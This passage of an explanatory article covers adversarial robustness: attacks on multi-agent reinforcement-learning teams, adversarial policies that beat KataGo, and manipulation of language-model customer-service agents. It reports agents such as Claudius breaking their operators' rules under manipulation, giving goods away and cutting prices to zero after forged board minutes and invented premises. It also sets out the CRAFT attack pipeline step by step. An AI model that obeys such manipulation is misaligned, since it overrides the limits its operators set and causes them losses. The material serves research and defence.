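| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 | 618.7 | 626.6 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 26.3 | 632.9 | 634.9 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 35.3 | 43.1 | 46.8 | 542.7 | 552.4 |

The cost rose for every method, and with three compromised agents the average reward was slightly higher than normal. The results varied a lot between episodes, so these small gains may mean little, but the reward shows no sign of the drop an operator would look for.

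Random errors of the same maximum size affected the teams very differently. With three agents affected, they raised the MACPO team's cost to 128.8, almost as much as the deliberate attack did, but the reward fell to 497.4. The MAPPO-Lag team had no violations however many agents the random errors affected, so an engineer who tested it only with noisy sensors would have concluded that it was safe.

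### When the compensation runs out

The argument for cooperative resistance depends on several conditions, and each suggests a way for the compensation to fail.

To compensate, the benign agents need some influence over the cost. In the robot-hand task, the cost depends on a single finger, so agents that control other fingers can probably affect it only through the objects they are holding. The benign agents also need room to adjust their actions, which a car already braking as hard as it can does not have. The calculation covers only small changes, so a larger one may raise the cost by more than the benign agents can offset. The equation also describes agents that compute a new best response on the spot. Trained policies usually stay fixed after deployment, so they compensate only as far as they learned to during training.

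Each additional compromised agent makes the problem worse in two ways, because it adds to the harm and leaves fewer agents to offset it. Zhu and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much one step of tampering can add to the expected cost:

increase ≤ 2m²εLK

Here m is the number of compromised agents, ε is the largest error the attacker may add, L measures how sharply a policy reacts to a change in what it observes, and K caps how much one agent's action can affect the cost. The number m is squared because, as it grows, more agents act wrongly and their actions can also do more damage together, so compromising three agents instead of one raises the limit ninefold.

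The measured harm grew more slowly than the limit as the attacker compromised more agents. In the robot-hand test, compromising three agents raised the cost 1.6 to 3.2 times as much as compromising one, depending on the training method. The number of compromised agents still mattered, as the limit implies. In a test with a simulated running robot, compromising more agents generally raised the cost more than using larger errors did, and larger errors sometimes did no additional harm.

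None of these results measures how much the benign agents compensate, or the point at which they no longer can. The most direct evidence comes from a simulated road junction with six cars. Zhu and colleagues predicted the benign cars' next actions more accurately when they accounted for resistance. The cars also changed their actions more as the cost rose, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as stronger resistance. But cars in a dangerous situation would change their actions more anyway. A better test would repeat each attack with the benign agents held to their normal actions and compare the costs.

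Zhu and colleagues also argue that safety rules make a team easier to attack, because agents that rely on each other to respect shared limits are more predictable. This is plausible, but their main experiments compare different attacks on safety-trained teams and don't compare those teams with teams trained without safety rules. As a defence, they suggest monitoring the safety cost as well as the reward, and raising an alarm when the observed cost differs from the predicted cost. They also suggest training teams on tampered observations, which has made single agents more robust.

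### Why adversarial training turns into sabotage

One possible fix is to train each agent with a partner that tries to make it fail. This works well in games such as chess, where one player's loss is the other's gain. But in a cooperative game, the adversary soon learns to wreck the task. Lauffer and colleagues call this **self-sabotage** because the adversary also ruins its own reward.

A small game like theirs shows the problem. The learner chooses A or B, its partner chooses C, D or E, and both receive the number in the table.

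| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary that minimises the learner's reward always plays E. The learner then gets −1 whatever it does, so it learns nothing, not even how to handle a partner who likes D.

Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be the best possible choice with at least one partner. If U is the learner's reward, v the learner's policy and h the adversary's, the adversary solves

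minimise U(v, h) subject to h being a best response to some policy v′

E is never a best response, so the adversary can't use it. If the learner always plays A, the adversary can play D, which is the best response to a partner who plays B. The learner then gains by playing B more often. Training settles when the learner plays A and B equally often, which earns 0.5 on average against any rational partner.

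The rationality condition is another bound on behaviour, which excludes sabotage but allows competent partners with unfamiliar habits, such as the cook who moves counterclockwise.

### Training with rational adversaries

A computer can't easily check whether a policy is the best response to any of countless possible partners. *Rational policy gradient*, the method that Lauffer and colleagues propose, avoids the check by giving each adversary a training partner called a manipulator. Training repeats these steps:

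1. The adversary practises with its manipulator and learns to earn as much reward as it can. This keeps it close to a best response to a real policy.
2. The method calculates how a small change in the manipulator's play would alter what the adversary learns next.
3. It changes the manipulator so that the adversary's new habits work badly with the learner.
4. The learner practises with the adversary and adapts to those habits.

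The adversary only learns awkward habits from a partner, the manipulator, and never tries to do harm itself. The researchers discard the manipulators after training.

The method was tested in a game where two players earn points by collecting coins of the same colour and can't see each other's positions. The table shows the average reward of agents trained in five ways. One rational attack searches for a partner that gives the agent a low reward, and the other searches for a partner with which the agent does badly but another agent does well, while the saboteur may do anything.

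| Training | During training | Rational, low reward | Rational, others do well | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rational adversarial training | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0 |
| PAIRED with rational adversary | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Rational diversity training | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0 |

PAIRED trains an agent with partners that produce the largest gap between its performance and another agent's. Diversity training searches for agents that do well with their own partners but badly with each other's. The agent learned nothing useful from ordinary adversarial training. With the rationality condition, adversarial training and PAIRED produced agents that did reasonably well against both rational attacks. Self-play failed badly against one of those attacks, and diversity training did little better against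 it.

Diversity training did better in the cooking game. Without the condition, agents scored 240 with their own partners but only 1.25 with other partners, because they blocked those partners by standing in front of the plate dispenser. With the condition, they scored 240 with both.

Every agent scored zero when paired with the saboteur. The saboteur collected no coins, so its partner could never earn a reward, however it was trained. Rational policy gradient therefore helps agents work with unfamiliar teammates, but it doesn't help when a teammate has been hijacked.

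Safety is often achievable when liveness (finishing the task) isn't, as with blocked robotaxis. A hijacked teammate can always hold up work that needs two agents, but it can't always force a collision. Engineers training for safety can therefore let the adversary do anything, as long as each exercise starts outside the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which that adversary can force a collision. Keeping only avoidable crashes in training, as in the driving research, applies the same idea to a single car.

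### Looking for failures without an attacker

Teams also fail when nobody interferes with them, and engineers can look for such failures before an attacker does. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a simple warning sign. Many agents estimate how much reward they will collect from a given state. Teammates that share a reward should roughly agree, so if one expects 100 and another expects 20, they are probably about to miscoordinate. The researchers add up the disagreements between all pairs:

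G(s) = Σ |Qᵢ(s) − Qⱼ(s)|

Qᵢ(s) is agent i's estimate for state s if it takes its best action. The method runs a test only if G is higher at the starting state than at about 90% of ordinary starting states. This check takes little compute because it doesn't require running the simulation.

In one game, an agent that knows the destination has to direct another that can move. Gross and colleagues counted a test as a failure if its reward was as low as the bottom 5% in random testing. For agents with separate networks, a search that bred new starting positions from the worst ones so far raised the failure rate to 10.8%. Adding the disagreement check raised it to 22.7% (1,008 of 4,444 tests). Low reward often, though not always, went with poor coordination. In another game, agents with separate networks collided in 48% of failed episodes and 22% of the rest.

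The check doesn't always help. For one team of three agents that shared a network, using it with random tests lowered the failure rate to 3.4%. In a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, between 63% and 85% of failures involved no unusual disagreement at any point, because the agents agreed on a wrong prediction of what would happen.

An operator could also monitor disagreement while a team is working, which might reveal a teammate with false information. However, Gross and colleagues tested only teams that nobody had tampered with, and an attacker who knew about the monitor could try to keep the estimates close together. The monitor would also raise many false alarms. For two agents with separate networks, disagreement passed the threshold at some point in 82% of failed episodes and 38% of the others. Only about 6% of episodes failed, so roughly seven out of eight alarms would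 have been false.

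## Go programs trained only against opponents

The cars, drones and cooks in the earlier cases mostly learned among others who helped them or at least meant no harm. If that is why attackers can exploit them, a program trained only against opponents should be much harder to exploit. The board game Go is a good test because one player's win is the other's loss. The rules also set the behaviour bound exactly, since an opponent may play any legal move and nothing else.

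The best Go programs learn by **self-play**, playing a huge number of games against themselves and training on the results. They beat top professionals. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that human amateurs can beat, yet it won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available program at the time.

### A robot that wins by lying down

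The method grew out of earlier work on simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied games between two humanoid robots that had also learned by self-play. In one game, a runner wins by crossing a finish line and a blocker wins by stopping the runner. The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it, rewarding the blocker for winning. The new blocker's policy is an **adversarial policy**, which is a policy trained to defeat a particular opponent, called the victim.

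The new blocker trained for less than 3% as many steps as the runner had. It won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the new blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, although hiding the normal blocker's position made the runner lose more often. So the new blocker won because of what the runner saw, not by getting in its way.

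Retraining the runner against this blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new blocker trained against the retrained runner then won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner.

### How KataGo learns and how the adversary learned to beat it

KataGo has a neural network that takes a board position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A search then plays out the promising moves and evaluates the resulting positions, which makes KataGo stronger than the network alone. KataGo plays against itself, trains the network to predict the search's choices and the winners, and repeats the process with the improved network. Its only regular opponent therefore has the same strength and habits as it does. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (2026), the program's creator says he named it after kata, the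 martial-arts exercises that people practise without an opponent.

Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position, but had no access to its weights. Their adversary started from a random network, played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the full program, so it first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or one that searched more.

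A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by leading KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

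The researchers repeated the attack on the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The second adversary builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

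This adversary won all 1,048 of its games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes it far stronger than any human, the adversary won 97%. At ten million positions per move, it won 72% of only 50 games. More search helps KataGo, but searching that many positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so it isn't a practical defense. Training the adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

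Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without further training, against two other strong programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of its opponent's, and a player that loses to amateurs shouldn't win any games against either program.

People made the trick much more effective. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the ring against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai, so the weakness is probably not a quirk of one network.

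### Why a superhuman program misjudges a ring

Wu says nobody is entirely sure of the cause. He suspects the network relies on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for groups that loop back on themselves. One theory, from a discussion under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, is that the network adds up liberties from stone to stone and counts the same ones again each time around the ring. Counting correctly would take a more complicated method, which is hardly worth learning for such a rare shape.

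A example with made-up numbers shows why training doesn't fix such a flaw. Suppose that a ring decides one self-play game in 100,000, and that KataGo loses all of those games. Fixing the flaw would improve its results in self-play by 0.001 percentage points, far too little to stand out from everything else that training could improve. But an opponent who builds a ring in every game would almost always beat KataGo.

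### Three repairs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions containing rings. The resulting program defended well against the original adversary, but new adversaries still beat it with rings of other shapes. One instead set up a position in which KataGo gives up two stones, predicting that it can capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, a KataGo developer writes that the shape is harmless in most real games, and that the network's predictions in these positions don't change when the repetition rule does.

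The researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained that adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. Each version of KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it had already faced when allowed a little search, but the last version still lost to new adversaries. It had also become weaker at ordinary Go, and the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games when both used the same amount of search.

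KataGo used a convolutional network, which mainly combines information from neighbouring points, although Wu had also given it ways to gather information from the whole board at once. Such a network might learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. The researchers therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate any two points directly. It reached roughly the level of top human players, but it could also be beaten with rings.

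The table shows how the new adversaries performed. The third column gives the compute used for the attack as a share of the compute used to train the defended program.

| Defended program | Attack | Compute | Positions KataGo or the new program searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied the trap, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| Studied the trap, May 2024 | Ring | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
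| Studied the trap, May 2024 | Ring | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| Arms race | Ring, from the last round | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| Arms race | Ring, from the last round | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Arms race | Ring, new adversary | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The new adversary in the second-to-last row won only 4% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. The 467% for the transformer overstates that defence's success, because most of it is compute used to train the original adversary, which the attackers already had. Adapting that adversary took about three-quarters of the compute used to train the transformer program.

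In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to generate many varied attacks with less compute. They also suggest training a whole population of different players, since a program that only plays its equal may never explore the strategies that would expose its weaknesses.

### Where the matter stands

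With the network type apparently ruled out, Tseng and colleagues named self-play as a likely remaining cause. A later result weakens that explanation. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. Each network then played 720 games against the original ring adversary, from openings in which the ring was already on the board. A purely convolutional network lost 70% of its games, and one with some transformer layers lost 24%. The 70% loss rate suggests that the networks are vulnerable because rings are rare in the training games, whoever played them. However, both networks were much smaller than KataGo's, and one of them may have lost some games through general weakness. The 24% loss rate was against a fixed adversary that had never trained against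 the new network, and KataGo's own repair had also looked good in that kind of test.

In the 2026 interview, Wu says that the added examples let KataGo correctly judge the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". Rings vary in size, in their liberties, and in the fights inside and around them, so there are too many combinations to cover by example. People usually understand the idea after seeing a few. The KataGo project has since released transformer networks, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that they misread complicated fights less often. This improves average play, but KataGo's average play was already superhuman when the ring attack worked.

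### Is cooperation to blame at all?

KataGo failed even though it never had a cooperative partner. This supports the objection that the cars, robots and teams in the other cases may fail simply because they meet unfamiliar situations, and not because the people they learned from were cooperative. Researchers call a difference between the situations in training and those in use a **distribution shift**.

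Unfamiliar situations can cause failures even without an adversary. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a famous old Go problem full of unusual shapes, which earlier programs almost completely failed to handle. In a penalty shoot-out between simulated robots, Gleave and colleagues found that opponents that moved at random, or not at all, won up to half their games against robots that had never encountered such behaviour.

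But in the runner's game, those same strange opponents won less than 1% of the time, while the adversary won 86%. The runner could handle most unfamiliar behaviour, but the adversary had found some it couldn't. This is good evidence for the first half of a reply to the objection, which is that an adversary searches for a rare weakness and then uses it in every game, so the weakness's rarity in ordinary play is little protection.

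The second half of the reply is that cooperative training leaves a gap of its own. Let U(p, h) be the result for a machine with policy p when the other party follows policy h. The amount that an adversary can exploit is

gap(p) = maxₚ′ minₕ U(p′, h) − minₕ U(p, h)

The first term is the best result any policy could guarantee, and the second is the result p guarantees. In a game like Go, an idealised form of self-play provably ends with a gap of zero between them. KataGo's gap therefore comes from learning that fell short of the ideal, and better learning could in principle remove it. By contrast, even perfect training with gentle leaders would teach the following car from the earlier example to stay only 0.75 m behind the leader. If a crash counts as −1 and a safe journey as 0, the car's policy has a gap of 1, and more training with the same leaders won't reduce it. Gleave and colleagues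 chose purely competitive games for a similar reason, noting that even the best policy may be exploitable in a collaborative game such as driving.

The support for this half is mathematical. The experiments with Go programs and robots can't show how much the extra gap matters in practice, because none of their victims trained cooperatively. The cooking agent that failed with a counterclockwise partner doesn't show this either, since that partner was unfamiliar but not hostile.

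The objection is also partly true by definition, because meeting hostile people after training without them is itself a distribution shift. But cooperation affects which situations are missing from training. Rings of stones are scarce in self-play mostly by accident, whereas considerate drivers avoid braking dangerously because it is dangerous. Engineers can therefore guess many of the gaps left by cooperative training in advance, while nobody predicted KataGo's weakness to rings.

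An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would train three groups of following cars for the same amount of time, starting each car far enough back that a safe policy exists whatever the leader does. The first group would follow gentle leaders, the second would follow leaders that sometimes brake hard at random, and the third would follow leaders rewarded for causing a crash. A new adversary would then attack every car, using the same amount of compute on each. If the cars trained with random braking held up as well as those trained with hostile leaders, unfamiliarity would explain most of the failures. Repeating the experiment with ten times as much training would test for the extra gap, which should stay the same size in the cars trained with gentle leaders and shrink in those trained with hostile ones.

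## Customer-service and shop agents facing manipulative customers

A language model that serves a shop's customers was probably trained mostly on conversations with people who want help and describe their problem truthfully. AI labs publish too little of their training data for outsiders to measure this. But the usual training method is public, and it does little to discourage a model from accepting what a user says as true.

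The method is **preference training**. People read a user's message and two possible replies, and pick the better reply. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each reply a score r. In the standard version, the predicted chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

A reply that scores 2 points higher than another should win the comparison about 88% of the time. The laboratory then trains the language model to write high-scoring replies.

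Suppose a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken. Reply A apologises and offers a refund, while reply B asks for a photograph first. The person comparing the replies for training can't find out whether the parcel was broken, and if most such messages are honest, A looks like better service. Training then rewards believing the customer. This is an inference from how this kind of training works, since outsiders can't count such examples in a commercial model's training data.

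Laboratories also use adversarial data. Testers or other models try to obtain harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon, and training rewards the model for refusing. Asking for a discount isn't harmful in that sense, so a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests may have had little practice refusing customers who haggle.

### Awkward customers who tell the truth

The assumption that customers cooperate is easier to document in the tests that developers use. Many of these tests use **simulated users**, language models that play the customer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used set of such tests for an imaginary airline and an imaginary online shop. Each customer has a scripted goal. One, who is sad and in debt, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The agent has a written policy and tools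 that change the company's database. It passes if the database ends up in the one correct state and its replies contain the information the customer needs.

*T1-Bench* (2026) makes its simulated customers even easier to serve by limiting them to requests that the agent's tools can handle and steering them towards finishing the task efficiently. Real people don't always behave this way, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for them.

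Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) simulated four kinds of difficult customer in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*. Some ask for services that don't exist, such as a window seat when the booking system can't reserve seats. Others go off topic, lose their temper, or send messages that are too short or break off halfway. All of them tell the truth and eventually supply everything the agent needs.

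The researchers trained one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, only on successful booking conversations with cooperative customers, and another on equal shares of conversations with the four awkward types. The table shows how often each copy completed the booking correctly.

| Training conversations | Cooperative | Wants unavailable services | Goes off topic | Impatient | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
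| Cooperative customers only | 91.6% | 61.2% | 83.1% | 85.1% | 73.0% |
| Awkward customers | 93.5% | 85.7% | 87.4% | 89.6% | 78.4% |

This is direct evidence that training with cooperative people leaves gaps, and that examples of the missing behaviour can fill much of them. More capable models may need fewer of these examples. GPT-4.1-mini, without any of this training, scored 92.7% with cooperative customers and at least 88.2% with each single type of awkward customer.

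An agent could pass all of these tests and still accept anything a customer told it. But Shim and colleagues did find one result that bears on helpfulness. When customers became angry, all five models they tested apologised far more often, and some used so many of their permitted steps on apologies that they didn't finish the task. The researchers think preference training is the likely reason.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

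In *Project Vend*, Anthropic let a version of its model Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius had instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, looked for suppliers online, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler.

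The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. They talked it into handing out discount codes, which other people then used to argue their own prices down. It also gave some goods away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered staff a 25% discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

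Claudius did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions for making harmful substances. This pattern would be expected if adversarial training covered dangerous requests but not haggling, though one shop isn't enough evidence to establish the cause. Anthropic speculated that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests immediately.

Some of the losses came from mistakes that helpfulness doesn't explain and that an honest customer could have triggered. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from metal cubes, which Claudius priced below cost because it hadn't researched what they were worth. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells for $15 online, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

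### Better tools and a manager

Anthropic's follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers, and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also told it to research a new product's price and delivery time before making an offer, and counts this among the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

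Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. However, Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it denied. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up all of the revenue. Anthropic notes that Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. The fall in discounts is also hard to credit to any one change, because the staff had begun to tire of asking for them.

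The new arrangement worked much better with honest people than with people who made things up. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this and, after further persuasion, announced that an employee named Mihir was the actual chief executive. When another employee reported seeing people steal from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

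In November 2025 Anthropic lent the system to the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom. Joanna Stern, who hosted the machine there, describes the three-week trial in an article that To Vima reprinted. The first version, on Claude Sonnet 3.7, kept to its rules while only a few colleagues could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced a day of free goods. Another told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule, which the journalist had made up, and that it had to stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and gave both away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

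The second version used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and included the chief executive, Cash. It refused price cuts for a while, until a journalist produced a forged company document and forged board minutes. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's powers and all for-profit activity. Cash eventually accepted this, and everything was free again.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested another possible cause, that the model had more trouble keeping track of its goals as messages accumulated. The head of Anthropic's testing team also said this model had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude. The trial therefore shows that forged authority can work on such an agent, but it isn't a fair measure of how often it would work on a commercial one.

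The experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafés within a year, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a shop where an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock and pricing while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. The attendants can check some of what customers tell them, which Claudius could not do.

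### The same request from a different customer

Project Vend had no control group of honest customers. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, where two kinds of simulated customer made the same forbidden requests. The researchers picked 20 airline tasks from τ-bench in which the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. An attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the forbidden action.

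The plain customer comes from τ-bench and simply asks. The manipulative customer is a system called CRAFT, in which language models divide up the work:

1. One finds the parts of the airline's policy that affect the request.
2. Another invents a premise that would make the request acceptable, for example that the airline itself cancelled the flight.
3. A third lists true facts to keep quiet about, such as the type of ticket.
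4. The last one talks to the agent, and repeats or adapts the premise when the agent resists.

The researchers compared this with several cruder methods. GPT-4o played both the customer and the agent, and each customer tried each task four times.

| Customer's method | Success in a single attempt | At least one success in four |
|---|---|---|
| Planned false premise (CRAFT) | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Emotional pressure | 50.0% | 65.0% |
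| Saying that the old policy is cancelled | 47.5% | 70.0% |
| Insisting | 47.5% | 65.0% |
| Plain request | 42.5% | 60.0% |
| Telling the agent to play a character without rules | 35.0% | 50.0% |

The written policy was already weak, since simply asking for something forbidden worked in 34 of 80 conversations. CRAFT's planned deception raised that to 56. Across all 25 pairings of five models, the average success rate was 61.1% with CRAFT and 46.7% with plain requests, but when GPT-4o attacked DeepSeek-V3, deception added only about one percentage point.

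Inventing a false premise contributed much more to CRAFT's success than hiding facts did. Without the part of CRAFT that invents the premise, success fell from 70.0% to 46.6%. Without the part that lists facts to hide, it fell only to 67.5%, a difference of two conversations in 80. This result gives little support to Nakash and colleagues' claim that hiding facts is important, since agents apparently believed the false premise whether or not the customer also hid facts.

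### How a lie satisfies a written rule

An airline's customer-service agent applies the company's policy to facts it learns partly from company records and partly from the customer. Let r be the records the agent has looked up, m what the customer says, and C(r, m) a test that is true if the policy allows the action on those facts. The agent acts whenever C(r, m) is true. If every customer is honest, m is accurate, so the agent takes only actions the policy allows. This depends on customers making only true statements, an assumption that isn't written in the policy.

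A dishonest customer can choose m freely and gets the forbidden action if

∃m C(r, m)

The agent can then break the policy while following it correctly on the facts it believes. A worst-case version would act only if

∀m C(r, m)

The customer's words then can't turn a refusal into an approval.

Suppose the policy allows a cancellation if the customer has insurance and is ill. An agent that always checks the records will catch customers who lie about having insurance, but an insured customer can still lie about being ill, because the records don't show illness. To satisfy the worst-case version of the constraint, the agent would have to refuse everyone who says they are ill, including those telling the truth, unless it can get proof.

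Yao and colleagues' τ-bench enforces some rules in software and leaves others to the agent. The software rejects a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, whatever the customer tells the agent. But the agent has to enter the number of bags a passenger must pay for, and the software accepts any number.

Nakash and colleagues also ran 30 shop tasks with a rule that relied less on the customer's word. Before changing an order, the agent had to ask for a secret code and check it with a tool, which always reported that the code was wrong. With GPT-4o as both agent and customer, CRAFT succeeded in 2.5% of conversations and plain requests in none. This suggests that a clear check helps a lot, although the requests differed from those in the airline tasks. But the agent still has to run the check and accept the result. Qwen2.5-70B acted without a valid code in 31.7% of conversations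 with CRAFT and 18.3% of those with plain requests.

### Reminders and second attempts

Nakash and colleagues tried three defences that change only the agent's instructions. One tells the agent that the policy outranks anything the customer says. Another repeats the whole policy before each reply, and the third repeats only the parts relevant to the request. The table averages their airline results over five models, with GPT-4o playing the customer.

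| Defence | Plain request, one attempt | CRAFT, one attempt | CRAFT, at least one success in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 68% | 85% |
| Policy outranks customer | 50% | 64% | 84% |
| Full policy repeated | 42% | 57% | 79% |
| Relevant parts repeated | 34% | 51% | 76% |

Ranking the policy above the customer hardly helped. That makes sense if the agent thinks the policy permits the action, because it then sees no conflict to resolve. Repeating the relevant parts of the policy may work better because it draws attention to the conditions the agent should check. With GPT-4o as the agent, repeating them cut CRAFT's single-attempt success rate from 70% to 36%.

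The last column matters because a customer can end the chat and start another. If c of n recorded attempts succeeded, the chance that at least one of k attempts picked from them was a success is

1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

An attack that worked in one of four attempts therefore counts as a 25% success rate for one attempt, 50% for two and 100% for four. Companies that report only the one-attempt rate will underestimate their losses to persistent customers. Unlike a person, CRAFT also doesn't learn from one attempt to the next. But it had the full text of the policy, which some companies keep private.

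### Newer models and fraudulent callers

Later models still have this problem. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with 100 scripted attempts to obtain undeserved benefits in ten kinds of customer service. Airline support was the easiest to exploit. The most consistently effective trick was to split a request into innocent-looking parts and have the agent put them together. However, each attempt was a single message, and the agents had no tools or records for checking it.

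In *FraudBench*, Pai and Xian (2026) simulated a bank with 125 customers, 698 policy documents, and tools that can reset a PIN or move money. They wrote 150 fraud attempts for a simulated caller, who changes tactics when the agent resists, and tested four agents on 107 of them. Gemini 3.6 Flash handled 64.5% of the calls safely, Nemotron-3 Ultra 57.9%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 53.3% and gpt-oss-120b 49.5%. The agents received the relevant policy documents in these runs. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find them itself, its score fell to 51.0%.

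An agent could fail a call even if the caller stole no money, because passing also depended on other requirements, such as recognising the warning sign or giving the right reason when transferring the call to a person. A language model judged the transcripts, and each agent had only one attempt at each call. The results leave out the strongest models of 2026.

The four agents together handled 30 of 36 card-fraud calls safely, but only 5 of 36 calls about money mules, people who pass stolen money through their own accounts. A money mule can be a genuine customer using their own account, so checking the caller's identity reveals nothing wrong. The caller lies about where the money came from or what it is for, and the records may not show that the caller is lying.

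Some calls are dangerous only because of what happened earlier. For example, a caller admits that some money is other people's wages, then asks to move it between two accounts in the caller's own name. The transfer would be fine without the admission. Safety therefore depends on the conversation so far, much as a self-driving car's safety in the Deception Game depended on its belief about a pedestrian. In the 17 longest attacks of this sort, the agents were safe in 37% of cases, compared with 60% in the other calls.

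The choice of attacker may have made the agents look safer than they are. Pai and Xian used a small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, as the caller because heavily safety-trained models such as Claude Fable 5 often declined to play a fraudster. In the airline tests, CRAFT succeeded against GPT-4o 70% of the time when GPT-4o ran the attack, but 42.5% of the time when the smaller GPT-4o-mini did.

Test designers have started to drop the assumption that customers are honest. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite customer-service tests so that the user tries to trick the agent into forbidden actions. It also adds decoy entries to the company's database.

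### What checking costs

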